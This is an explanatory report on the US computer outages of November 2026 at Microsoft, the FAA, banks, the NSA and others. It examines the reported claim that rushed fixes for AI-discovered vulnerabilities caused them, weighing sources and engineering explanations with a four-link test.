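# The US technology outages of November 2026 and the claim that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused them

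## What failed between November 11 and 17, 2026, and how security patching works

In mid-November 2026, computer failures hit seven large organizations in the United States: Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect classified government systems. Bank executives and NSA officials reportedly told members of Congress in private that rushed fixes for security flaws found by artificial intelligence were to blame, though the organizations publicly gave other causes or none. This report calls that claim the patching account. Judging it requires some knowledge of each failure and of how fixes normally reach a running system.

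| Organization | Start (Eastern time) | End | Services lost | People or flights affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Thursday, November 12, 11:20 a.m. | Friday, November 13, 11:10 a.m. | Exchange Online email above all; also Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive, Copilot and others | Customers in at least 74 countries |
| FAA | Friday, November 13 | Same day, after about five hours | Communications at 17 air traffic centers; all departures nationwide | About 12,462 cancellations that day, not all due to the failure |
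| JPMorgan Chase | Monday, November 16 | Normal again by Tuesday, November 17 | Online accounts; some payments to and from other banks | Thousands of customers reported trouble |
| United Airlines | Monday, November 16 | Same day, after about 1 hour 40 minutes | Crew messaging; final aircraft weights | About 600 delayed flights that evening, an unknown share of them due to the failure |
| Apple | Tuesday, November 17, morning | Same day | App Store, Apple Music, AppleCare; trouble with iCloud sign-in | Thousands of user reports |
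| Marriott | Tuesday, November 17, about 9:17 a.m. | By November 18 | Account sign-in and booking, on the website and in the app | Hundreds of user reports |
| NSA | Tuesday, November 17 | No official time; some outlets reported a return by November 18 | NSANet, the agency's internal classified network | NSA employees, number not public |

The Microsoft failure began on November 12, according to the company's *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued on November 20. It lasted almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of that report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. The Associated Press article *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) first dated the outage to Friday, then corrected it to Thursday. Some accounts give November 11, probably because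 they confuse the outage with a separate problem that took nearly 14 percent of the relevant server capacity out of service that day, described in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

The end of the Microsoft outage is harder to date than the start, because Microsoft went on clearing delayed email after access returned. It declared the incident resolved only at 04:15 UTC on Saturday, almost 36 hours after the outage began. This probably explains why some headlines, such as Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026), reported a longer outage than Microsoft did. Businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines lost services. Holt (2026), in *Microsoft services are returning after an outage*, adds schools and the US House of Representatives.

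On Friday the FAA ordered a ground stop, which holds flights on the ground before departure, at every US airport. The agency first attributed it to "communication issues impacting multiple Air Route Traffic Control Centers," according to Altman and Rogoway's *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* (2026). Controllers at these 22 centers direct aircraft at high altitude between airports. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that 17 centers were disrupted, and CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) reports that the stop lasted about five hours. The only other nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001, was in January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

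The FAA's figure covers all of November 13, and the agency said the stop did not cause all of those cancellations. Recovery took days. ABC News' *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights* (2026) reports that the tracking site FlightAware still showed more than 340 cancellations and 5,000 delays nationwide on Monday afternoon, though some of those would occur on any busy Monday. The pilots' union supplied the list of systems that United lost that day. ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026) gives the length of the United outage and the number of late flights. Aircraft already in the air kept flying normally, as did United Express, the airline's regional network.

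JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the table and the one that confirmed a fault of its own. Customers of Bank of America and other institutions also reported trouble that Monday, according to CBS News' *Major U.S. banks report widespread service outages* (2026). Bank of America and Citigroup had no problems with their own services, according to Bussewitz and Sweet, but their customers could run into delays when dealing with Chase. Payments through Zelle, a transfer network that the big banks own, also slowed for some people. Chase confirmed on Tuesday that its systems were working normally, according to ABC News' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026).

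The numbers for Apple and Marriott come from Downdetector, a website that counts user complaints about services, which can be wrong or misdirected. On the same Tuesday, thousands of people reported trouble with Gmail, but Google saw no evidence of a broad disruption, according to Xinhua's *Apple, other major companies report technology outages in US* (2026). Users also reported that Apple Pay had failed, but Apple's list of affected services did not include it when checked in the early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Says Internal Update Disrupted App Store, iCloud Services* (2026). CBS News' *Apple restores services after internal update caused outages* (2026) reported that Apple's status page later showed everything restored. Marriott's starting time of about 9:17 a.m. is only when complaints began to climb, according to Ata (2026) in *Marriott customers report widespread login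 and booking problems on website and app*. Marriott told Xinhua that it had resolved a problem with account sign-ins.

The NSA outage is the least well documented. *Highly classified US national security communications network goes down, sources say* (Bertrand, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) relied on six unnamed people. The agency then confirmed a "temporary degradation" of some internal systems and said its mission-critical capabilities still worked, according to *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). It also staggered staff arrival times, according to *NSA internal classified network goes down* (Semblen, 2026), a digest of other outlets' coverage.

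### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break in or cause harm. Suppose a program sets aside room for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length. If an attacker enters 300 characters, the extra ones spill into neighboring memory, where the program keeps information about what to do next. By choosing those characters carefully, the attacker can make the machine run their commands. The program may work for twenty years without trouble because ordinary names fit in the space provided.

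A patch is a change to software that fixes a fault, in this report usually a security flaw. In the example, it could be a single line that rejects names over 100 characters. Writing that line is often the quickest step. The vendor's engineers first have to reproduce the flaw and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. After writing the patch, they test whether it stops the attack and whether the rest of the product still works. The second test takes longer, and it can't cover every case because customers run the product alongside thousands of other programs, on machines the vendor has never seen.

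Microsoft's *OP1186186* (2025), a notice about a fault that stopped people from installing its office programs, describes a repair halfway through this process. The repair was not a security patch, but the stages are the same. Engineers had validated the corrected build for one version and begun deploying it, while the build for another version still awaited final validation.

When testing is finished, the vendor releases the patch, usually with a short advisory that lists the affected versions and rates the severity of the flaw. Microsoft has long published its main batch of patches on the second Tuesday of the month, which in November 2026 fell on the 10th. Each customer's staff then have to find every machine that runs an affected version, test the patch on a copy of the system, install it at a quiet hour, restart what needs restarting, and check that everything works again. With a cloud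 service such as Microsoft 365, the provider patches its own servers, and customers may never learn that anything changed.

Change management is the process of approving, testing, scheduling and monitoring changes to a running system, and undoing them if necessary. Much of the protection comes from staged rollout, in which staff install a change on a few machines and continue to the rest only if those keep working. If something still breaks, they can attempt a rollback to the last working version. On June 11, 2026, a faulty deployment disrupted Microsoft 365 from 8:00 p.m. UTC, and engineers had reversed it by 9:56 p.m., according to Microsoft's *MO1387691* (2026).

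In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to its Windows customers without releasing it in stages, and about 8.5 million machines crashed. The company withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. When the defective update is a security patch, rolling it back also reopens the hole it was meant to close.

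Patching is harder on a legacy system, meaning old hardware or software still in use. The vendor may no longer write patches for it. Often there is no second copy to test on, and the people who understood the system have retired. Air traffic control and banking can't close for a week while someone replaces their systems. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade aging systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

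### How installing a patch can break a working system

The simplest problem a patch can cause is incompatibility. A patch may turn off an outdated encryption method because attackers have learned to break it. If a payroll server from 2009 supports no other method, it loses its connection as soon as the patch is installed, and employees don't get paid even though the patch worked as intended.

Patches sometimes add or reset settings, and a wrong setting can bring down software even when its code has no faults. On October 29, 2025, "a problematic configuration change" in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, disrupted Microsoft 365 for more than eight hours, according to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025). Besides reloading the right settings, engineers had to restore traffic gradually to avoid overloading the recovering services, as Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's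 users, explains.

Even flawless patches can lead to an overload if staff take too many servers out of service at once. If ten servers each run at 70 percent of capacity and staff take two down for patching, the other eight run at about 88 percent, which is tight but workable. If staff take down four, the load on the remaining six rises to 117 percent of what they can handle. When one of those stops responding, its share moves to the other five, and their load rises to 140 percent. Meanwhile, users keep pressing "retry," and a server that restarts receives the whole backlog at once.

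Latent defects are faults that sit unnoticed in a system until a later event triggers them. A restart is a common trigger. A server can run for a year on settings it loaded into memory at startup, even if the file that holds those settings has since become corrupted. When a patch requires a restart, the server reads the damaged file and fails to come back. Removing the patch does not help, because the patch did not cause the fault. Heavy load can also trigger a latent defect. At Microsoft on November 12, it exposed a defect from a July update that had gone unnoticed for more than three months.

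These cases matter for assigning blame because when an outage starts ten minutes after a patch, the patch may have caused it entirely or only affected when it happened.

### Why a published fix starts a race

Organizations can reduce such risks by testing a patch before they install it, but delay is dangerous once the patch is public. Anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and use the differences to find the flaw. Attackers can then write code that exploits the flaw on any machine still without the patch. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation published a fix for Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. The credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on a system that needed it, and from May intruders used the flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people.

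In 2026 AI models sped up this race for both defenders and attackers. A model can read code much faster than a human reviewer, find places where a program seems to trust input it should check, and write and run a test attack. The AI company Anthropic put the number of flaws that its Claude Mythos model had discovered in existing programs at over 10,000, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and government agencies now run AI models on their own systems and know that attackers have similar tools. An AI-found flaw is any vulnerability that an AI model discovered, whether a defender or an attacker ran the model. Models also help attackers work backward from a new patch to the flaw it fixes. An organization with a long queue of patches can either leave known flaws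 unfixed for a few more weeks or cut short the testing and staging that keep its systems running.

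## What bank executives and NSA officials reportedly told Congress

The claim that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws caused the outages became public through a single news story. On November 17, 2026, Jeff Stein reported in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress this explanation for the week's outages, citing three unnamed people familiar with the private conversations. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), a post on a technology forum, reproduces the story's main passages.

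One of the three was probably a congressional official quoted by Stein who had been briefed. The official said that AI models were identifying "massive vulnerabilities," that this made patching more urgent, and that organizations were trying to install many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for." According to the sources, as reported by Stanciuc, the fixes temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

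"The system" is vague, and the two most likely readings describe different failures. If the official meant the computers, staff may have taken too many servers out of service at once. If the official meant the staff and their change management, there were more patches than people could test, and a bad one got through. A detailed incident report could show which happened.

According to the story's subheading, AI identified gaps but did not cause the disruptions. On this account, AI only found the flaws, and people decided how quickly to fix them and how much testing to do first.

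### How much the story can prove

Stein's sources knew about conversations, not necessarily about the outages themselves. An engineer's finding would have passed through executives or agency officials, then members of Congress or their staff, before it reached a reporter. Details get lost on the way. For example, an engineer might find that a restart after patching exposed an old fault, while a senator might hear only that patching caused the outage. If all three sources heard about the same meeting, their accounts also don't independently confirm each other.

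Outsiders can check little of the story because it names no failed system, patch or vulnerability and cites no document such as an incident report or briefing note.

It is also unclear which outages the claim covers. Stein wrote of "this week's" outages on a Tuesday. Read literally, that includes JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple, Marriott and the NSA, but not Microsoft or the FAA, whose failures began the week before. Outlets that retold the story included both. Bank executives and NSA officials could speak with authority about their own systems but had no obvious way of knowing why Apple's App Store went down, so the story is mainly evidence about the banks and the NSA.

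The people who reportedly spoke to Congress had mixed motives. A bank that broke something while fixing a dangerous flaw looks more diligent than one with an unexplained bug, and blaming AI draws attention away from years of underinvestment in old systems. But they were also admitting their own failure to lawmakers whose goodwill they need. Their reported account is a good reason to investigate patching, but it can't establish the cause of any outage by itself.

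### Which outlets confirmed it and which repeated it

Fortune came closest to confirming the story. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told the magazine that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages." Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, which oversees the NSA. The statement ties part of the claim to an identifiable office, but it covers only the NSA and the banks. Warner's office may also have learned this in the same conversations that Stein's sources described, or may even have been one of those sources, so its statement is not independent evidence of what failed.

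The NSA part has better support. On the day the Sun story appeared, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton connected the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, quotes a television interview in which Clayton said patching had caused some systems "to not come back up." CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributes the same explanation to Clayton and multiple sources. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, repeated Clayton's explanation on November 20. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, not PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

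None of this shows that AI found the flaw or that haste made the patch fail. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said Clayton was right but left open whether AI had found the flaw. Matishak reported on November 18 that this was still unknown. The NSA had published an advisory in October recommending critical PHP patches. If those patches caused the trouble, the agency may have had weeks to test them.

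Nobody has offered comparable support for the patching account of the banks' outages. JPMorgan publicly blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system," according to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026). The statement doesn't mention a patch, but it is compatible with the patching account because a patch can introduce or expose a bug. On November 24, ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) still reported only the "software bug" as JPMorgan's explanation.

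Two people told Reuters that banking regulators had contacted lenders to make sure the incidents were contained and did not stem from a cyberattack. One of them said Treasury officials were asking questions too. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) does not show what the banks told regulators.

Other coverage added no sources of its own. Stanciuc wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified the Sun's report. Tangermann used the same quotation from a congressional official, as did the Daily Mail's Ibbetson (2026) in *Inside the secret briefings*. All four accounts came from Stein, though a reader who came across them on November 18 may have thought that four newsrooms had confirmed the claim.

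### What outside experts added

The experts who spoke to reporters mostly found the patching account believable. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. They also alter components that everything else depends on, so a mistake in one can spread widely. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more definite and wrote on X that some of the outages were "a consequence of a deluge of patches." In the passages Forlini quotes, Arora does not say which outages.

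The experts in Forlini's article disagree about what went wrong. Jeff Collins, the head of the IT company WanAware, says the problem is that AI finds flaws faster than people can test and install the fixes. Amit Shah, the founder of InstaLILY AI, puts more of the blame on how organizations use the tools. Shah argues that an AI model may find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it, and that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it touches. Shah calls this "a failure of implementation." Unlike the Sun's account, Shah's has AI recommending the fix as well as finding the flaw.

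Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects Shah's label but agrees that the volume of fixes pushes staff into installing updates they haven't fully tested. Steinhauer sees this as a phase organizations have to go through, since discoveries should peak and then decline as developers repair the underlying problems. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. The comparison fits planned downtime better than it fits a bank whose customers suddenly can't reach their accounts, because a transportation department can announce a closure and arrange a detour.

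All of these experts work outside the organizations that failed, and several sell security or AI products. They know how patching usually goes wrong, which makes the account plausible but does not show that it is true of any particular outage.

Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to an October CNBC report that Forlini cites. This is strong evidence that at least one large bank was patching AI-found flaws on a huge scale. Forlini also lists Bank of America among the banks that suffered outages, but the Associated Press reported that the bank's own services had no problems. So the bank with the best-documented patching effort apparently stayed up, and its hiring doesn't show what Chase was doing on November 16.

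By November 24, opinion had not changed much. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that the detection of flaws had improved dramatically, but fixing them had not sped up as much. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at the same university, said "no one has fully explained anything" beyond acknowledging that patches had caused outages.

### Whether the Crosscheck verdict is fair

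The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined the Sun's story the day after it appeared. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the central claim misleading, namely that bank chiefs and the NSA told Congress that AI-driven patches had overwhelmed systems and caused the outages. It also examined two claims that it thought the story implied, and rated both unproven:

- The outages came from a new, systemic risk, in which AI-accelerated patching overwhelms legacy systems.
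- Officials were more candid about this cause in private than in public.

"Unproven" is a fair rating for the claim of systemic risk, because nobody had published enough about the individual failures to show a common cause. The claim about candor has a further weakness, because officials were already discussing patching in public. Clayton had done so on television on November 17. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that week that company patches were at times "creating short-term disruption in the way the system works." Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Clayton told a House hearing on November 18 that the rate of patching was increasing. If officials were more open in private, the difference was probably in how firmly they blamed AI-found flaws.

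The "misleading" rating is harder to defend. Crosscheck's summary presents the official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA as contradicting the Sun's account. The FAA's explanation does contradict it, at least if the account covers every outage, because officials traced the ground stop to the replacement of copper wire with fiber-optic cable, which is not a security patch. The NSA's explanation of scheduled maintenance is compatible with the account, since such maintenance normally includes installing patches and Clayton had already named patching as the cause. JPMorgan's explanation of a "software bug" neither supports the account nor rules it out.

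The central claim also combines two questions: whether the conversations took place as the sources described, and whether patching caused all the outages. None of the three public explanations bears on the first question, but the doubts about the second are justified. "Unproven" would have suited the claim about the banks, and the NSA part deserved a better rating than that. Crosscheck is right, though, that "AI-driven patches" is misleading.

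### How headlines changed the claim

"AI-driven patches" can mean patches that people installed because AI had found flaws, or patches that AI wrote. Only the first meaning fits the Sun's account. Slashdot used the phrase in the headline of its excerpt, and ten minutes later a reader commented that "AI-generated patches" were probably the larger issue.

Tangermann's headline for Futurism went further, stating that the banks and the NSA "admit" that "It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages." This presents a second-hand account as a confession and treats AI as the cause of the failures rather than the finder of the flaws. The article itself is more careful, describing organizations that inadvertently overwhelmed their own systems and acknowledging "nuance in exactly how" AI played a role.

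The Daily Mail called the private conversations "secret briefings" and promised in the headline of Ibbetson's article to reveal "what really crashed their systems," as if the public explanations were a cover story. The article contrasts the briefings with Rubio's statement that there was no evidence the incidents were linked, but both could be true. Several organizations could each break their own systems while patching in a hurry, with only the pressure to patch in common and no shared attacker, shared software or direct link between the failures.

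Smaller wording changes also mattered. In the headline on Stanciuc's page, banks and the NSA "reportedly" blamed the patches, but the site omitted that word from the title it supplied for shared links. ABC News wrote in its headline that officials blamed a "push to fix vulnerabilities," but in the testimony it quoted, Clayton referred more broadly to "maintenance and technical changes." On November 17, the day before Forlini's article, Fortune ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets "under attack from rogue AI." That is nearly the opposite of the patching account, in which defenders caused the damage.

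### The four-link test

The patching account consists of four linked claims, and an outage fits the account only if all four are true. The four-link test rephrases these claims as questions to ask about each outage.

| Question | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no |
|---|---|---|
| Did a change trigger the outage? | The failure began during or soon after a change, and ideally ended when engineers undid it | A hardware fault, a surge in traffic or an attack, with no recent change involved |
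| Was the change a security patch? | The organization or its vendor identifies the vulnerability that the change was meant to fix | The change added a feature, replaced equipment or adjusted an ordinary setting |
| Had AI found the flaw? | The vendor or the discoverer credits an AI model | A person found the flaw without AI |
| Did haste or volume make it fail? | Staff skipped tests, cut short a staged rollout or installed too many patches at once | Staff followed their normal routine, or a latent defect would have surfaced at any restart |

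An account can seem likely at every step and still be more likely wrong than right. If each of the four answers has an 80 percent chance of being yes, given that the earlier ones were yes, the chance that all four are yes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

Whether haste caused the outages is the hardest question to answer from outside, because the answer depends on what would have happened if staff had taken more time. A short gap between a patch's release and its installation suggests haste, but some faults would get past even a month of testing. Internal records of which tests staff skipped would be much better evidence, but organizations rarely publish them.

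The test does not fit one kind of failure well. A bank might have so many AI-found flaws to fix that its staff rush a patch for a flaw that a person discovered. If that patch brings the system down, the answer to the third question is no, even though AI contributed to the pressure. Such a case would support a broader claim about AI and workload, but not the claim that a fix for an AI-found flaw caused the outage.

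## The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft traced its outage to a defect it had installed on its own servers in July, more than three months before the defect caused any trouble. It published a preliminary incident report on November 15 and a final one on November 20. Its engineering explanation is mostly evidence against the patching account. Outsiders have no such explanation for the banks or the NSA.

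### How the outage unfolded

Email was the worst affected service. Most users could not open their mailboxes in Outlook, on the web or in the phone apps, according to 365Fanatic. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive had trouble mainly where they rely on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Teams invitations went missing, and some workers switched to phone calls and pen and paper, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

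The times below come from Microsoft's incident reports, status records and posts on X. Millward (2026) collected some of those posts in *Microsoft 365 Outage* on the Friday evening.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, November 11, just after 8 p.m. | Teams traffic moves automatically onto the servers that also carry email |
| Thursday, November 12, 10:40 a.m. | Microsoft posts that it is investigating trouble with Teams in North America |
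| 11:20 a.m. | Official start of the outage |
| 12:09 p.m. | Microsoft posts that it has fully mitigated the Teams problem |
| Within two hours of the start | More than 80 percent of the servers that carry email stop responding |
| Friday, November 13, 2:20 a.m. | Engineers begin rolling out the repair |
| Friday morning | A spokesperson apologizes |
| 9:17 a.m. | Outlook on the web works normally worldwide |
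| 11:10 a.m. | Official end of the outage |
| 4:55 p.m. | Microsoft posts that recovery is holding and that it is still monitoring delayed email |
| 11:15 p.m. | Microsoft marks the email incident as resolved |

Microsoft's first post came 40 minutes before the outage's official start time and mentioned only Teams. Email had been failing for 49 minutes when the company announced that Teams was working again. The two problems may have had the same source. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Teams could switch to other servers but Exchange Online could not. Moving Teams would therefore have restored it without helping email.

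One of Microsoft's notices gave the start time as 10:05 GMT, more than six hours earlier. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, considers this an error. It could also reflect early trouble, because The Straits Times reports scattered server failures during the 15 hours before Microsoft recognized the outage. The Teams move on Wednesday evening is another likely reason some accounts date the outage to November 11.

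Some customers lost email for less than the full 24 hours. Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for IT professionals, began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours. Tangermann's phrase "days without access" overstates the outage's length. Microsoft gave incoming email extra time to arrive, so messages were delivered late instead of bouncing back to their senders. According to Office Watch, messages that people tried to send from Outlook's phone apps may have failed.

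### How a July fix disabled servers in November

A connection to Exchange Online first reaches a gateway server, which passes it on toward the user's mailbox. If the gateways stop responding, the mail is still there but nobody can get to it.

In July Microsoft began installing a Windows fix on these gateways. The fix passed load tests, which simulate heavy traffic, and then ran worldwide without trouble. But it had a defect that, according to Constantin, caused lock contention inside Windows under certain kinds of heavy load.

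A busy server runs many tasks at once, and some of them need the same piece of data. Programmers use a lock to keep two tasks from changing that data at the same time. One task takes the lock, and the others wait until it is free. The wait is usually too short to notice. But if tasks try to take the lock faster than it becomes free, a queue forms. The waiting tasks take up memory, and some also use processor time by repeatedly checking whether the lock is free. On Microsoft's gateways, the waiting tasks used up the memory and processor time, and the machines stopped responding.

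More powerful machines fared worse. Each processor core can run its own task, so a server with 64 cores can have 64 tasks competing for one lock, compared with eight on an eight-core server. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft usually tests updates on older and weaker machines to see whether a change will overload the weakest part of its cloud. That is sensible for most faults, but it kept the tests from revealing this one. The simulated traffic in the lab also differed from the traffic the gateways handled in November.

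Three conditions then coincided. Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways about 15 hours earlier, which added load and changed the mix of requests. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out of service, so the same traffic would have put about 16 percent more load on each remaining server. Finally, the American workday reached its peak. Microsoft's final report describes this combination as within normal operating limits, meaning that healthy servers would have handled the load.

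When the first gateways locked up, Microsoft's traffic controls sent their connections to servers that still worked. Those servers had the same defect, and under the added load they locked up too. If the last fifth of the servers had taken on all the traffic, each would have received five times its normal share. According to EconoTimes, the extra load came from this rerouting and not from an overall rise in traffic. The lack of an overall rise is also evidence against a denial-of-service attack.

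Barriers between regions should have kept the failure from spreading around the world, but they did not work. Microsoft had not yet explained why when Office Watch described the preliminary report on November 16. The July defect explains why a server froze, but not why a surge in American traffic cut off customers in Asia.

### Why recovery took almost a day

Restarting the frozen servers helped only briefly, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. Microsoft's automated recovery system was not built for a failure this broad, according to Constantin.

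Engineers also had trouble finding a change to undo. They can undo changes with a rollback or with feature flags, which are switches that turn off code without a new installation. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president in charge of Microsoft's workplace software, wrote on X that neither could quickly reverse a change made several months earlier.

Engineers began deploying a repair 15 hours after the official start of the outage. They had written a new update that made the Windows code work as it had before July. According to Office Watch, they then restarted the servers in groups, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe. The outage officially ended almost nine hours after the first installation.

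Microsoft could not move Exchange Online to different gateways because of its size, so email users had to wait for the repair. The company's planned improvements run into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic.

### How Microsoft's explanation changed

Microsoft first gave a different explanation in a statement on Friday, which Millward quotes. The company blamed an issue "during an earlier network capacity upgrade" that surfaced after "a recent network change," and it did not mention Windows or July.

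The "recent network change" may have been the Teams move. The upgrade is harder to match with the later reports, because adding network capacity is not the same as fixing Windows code. Microsoft may have installed the July fix as part of the upgrade, or the upgrade may have brought in the newer machines, on which the defect did the most damage. The incident reports deserve more weight than the Friday statement, which the company issued while engineers were still watching the recovery.

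A smaller change between the two incident reports may matter more to the claim that patching caused the outage. Microsoft attributed the missing 14 percent of capacity to an unrelated issue the day before the outage in its preliminary report, but attributed the reduced capacity to "planned maintenance" in the summary of its final report. Both probably describe the same loss, but the second description means Microsoft had deliberately taken at least some of the servers out of service.

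### Whether the outage fits the patching account

The first question in the four-link test is whether a change triggered the outage, and here the answer is only partly yes. The July fix created the defect, and service recovered as engineers removed it, but traffic and missing capacity set the defect off in November. Engineers also tried rolling back recent updates, but The Straits Times reports that this had no effect, which is direct evidence that a patch installed that week did not break the servers.

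It is less clear whether the July fix was a security patch. Office Watch calls it a Windows fix, EconoTimes a software fix and Constantin an update. Each term could equally describe a repair for slow connections or for a vulnerability. The fix was probably not an ordinary Windows security patch, because Microsoft made it only for its gateways and the defect was absent from standard Windows. A patch for a flaw in Windows would normally go to everyone who runs the affected version. But the gateways could have had their own vulnerability, in code that no customer uses.

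In a post titled *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams Users*, the IT services company Capstone Technologies Group dismisses a link between the outage and one vulnerability, CVE-2026-124194. This is weak evidence because the company has no inside information, and the dismissal covers only that one vulnerability.

No evidence connects the July fix to a flaw that AI had found. On Friday, Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents," but it was probably denying that hackers had attacked it or that an AI agent had broken something. That denial would not clearly cover a vulnerability that an AI model had found months earlier. Microsoft also made the statement two days before it told customers about the July fix.

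The weakest part of the claim, as applied to this outage, is that the fix was rushed. Microsoft's normal routine includes lab tests and a staged rollout, and this fix ran for more than three months without trouble. Another month of the same tests would probably have found nothing, because the engineers needed different machines and more realistic traffic. Testing on weaker machines was the company's usual practice, and nothing in its explanation suggests that work on other patches kept engineers from testing more broadly in July, though it may have.

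The evidence therefore points to a defect that had lain dormant for months, not a security fix released that week. Readers can easily miss this difference in coverage of the rushed-fix claim. Stanciuc lists the Microsoft outage among that week's failures, then mentions the record size of Microsoft's October security update. That update came about three months after the July fix, so it can't have introduced the defect. Stanciuc's list links to an article by Constantin about the July bug, which The Next Web had published two days earlier.

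Patching could still have played a smaller part if the planned maintenance included it. Microsoft's monthly security updates had come out the day before the capacity loss, but the timing alone is weak evidence, since planned maintenance can also mean replacing hardware or many other jobs. Microsoft did not say in its summary what the maintenance was for or what the July fix repaired. Even if the maintenance was security patching, it would have been one of three conditions that exposed an older fault, and Microsoft told customers that the lost capacity alone would not have caused the outage.

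## The nationwide ground stop of November 13

A little over four hours after the Microsoft outage officially ended, radar and radio signals became unreliable at air traffic control centers across the United States. The FAA traced the trouble to a new network device that a contractor was installing in Arkansas as part of a long move from copper wire to fiber-optic cable. This failure is the best documented of the seven. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered questions about it in Congress, and neither blamed a security patch.

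### From 3:30 to 8:15 p.m.

The trouble reached the FAA's en route centers at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern on Friday, November 13. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) summarizes the agency's account, in which the instability spread to 17 of the 22 centers. *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that radar and radio signals came and went on both the primary and backup lines.

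Controllers at these centers have to know where each aircraft is and be able to talk to its pilot. An intermittent signal can be harder to manage than one that fails completely, because a radar picture frozen for a few seconds may look up to date. The ground stop kept more aircraft from entering the airspace while technicians looked for the fault. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a page of questions and answers, describes a "technical problem" and calls the order a precaution.

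The contractor, L3Harris, stabilized the network by blocking two sites, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. Air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., four hours and 45 minutes after the trouble began, so some accounts say the stop lasted more than four hours and others say about five.

### How many flights the failure affected

Published counts range from nearly 8,000 flights to more than 18,000. FlightAware counted nearly 8,000 cancellations, while the FAA counted about 12,462. The two counts probably differ because a tracking site's total keeps rising through the evening as airlines cancel delayed flights, and because the FAA may count some flights that a public tracker misses. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, puts the cancellations from the stop and its aftermath at nearly 10,000 but gives no source.

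Reuters described the three-day figure of 18,000 flights in two ways. On November 30, it wrote that the failure "disrupted" more than 18,000 flights, which could include delays (The Straits Times, *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, 2026). Two days later, it wrote that airlines had canceled more than 18,000 (The Straits Times, *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, 2026).

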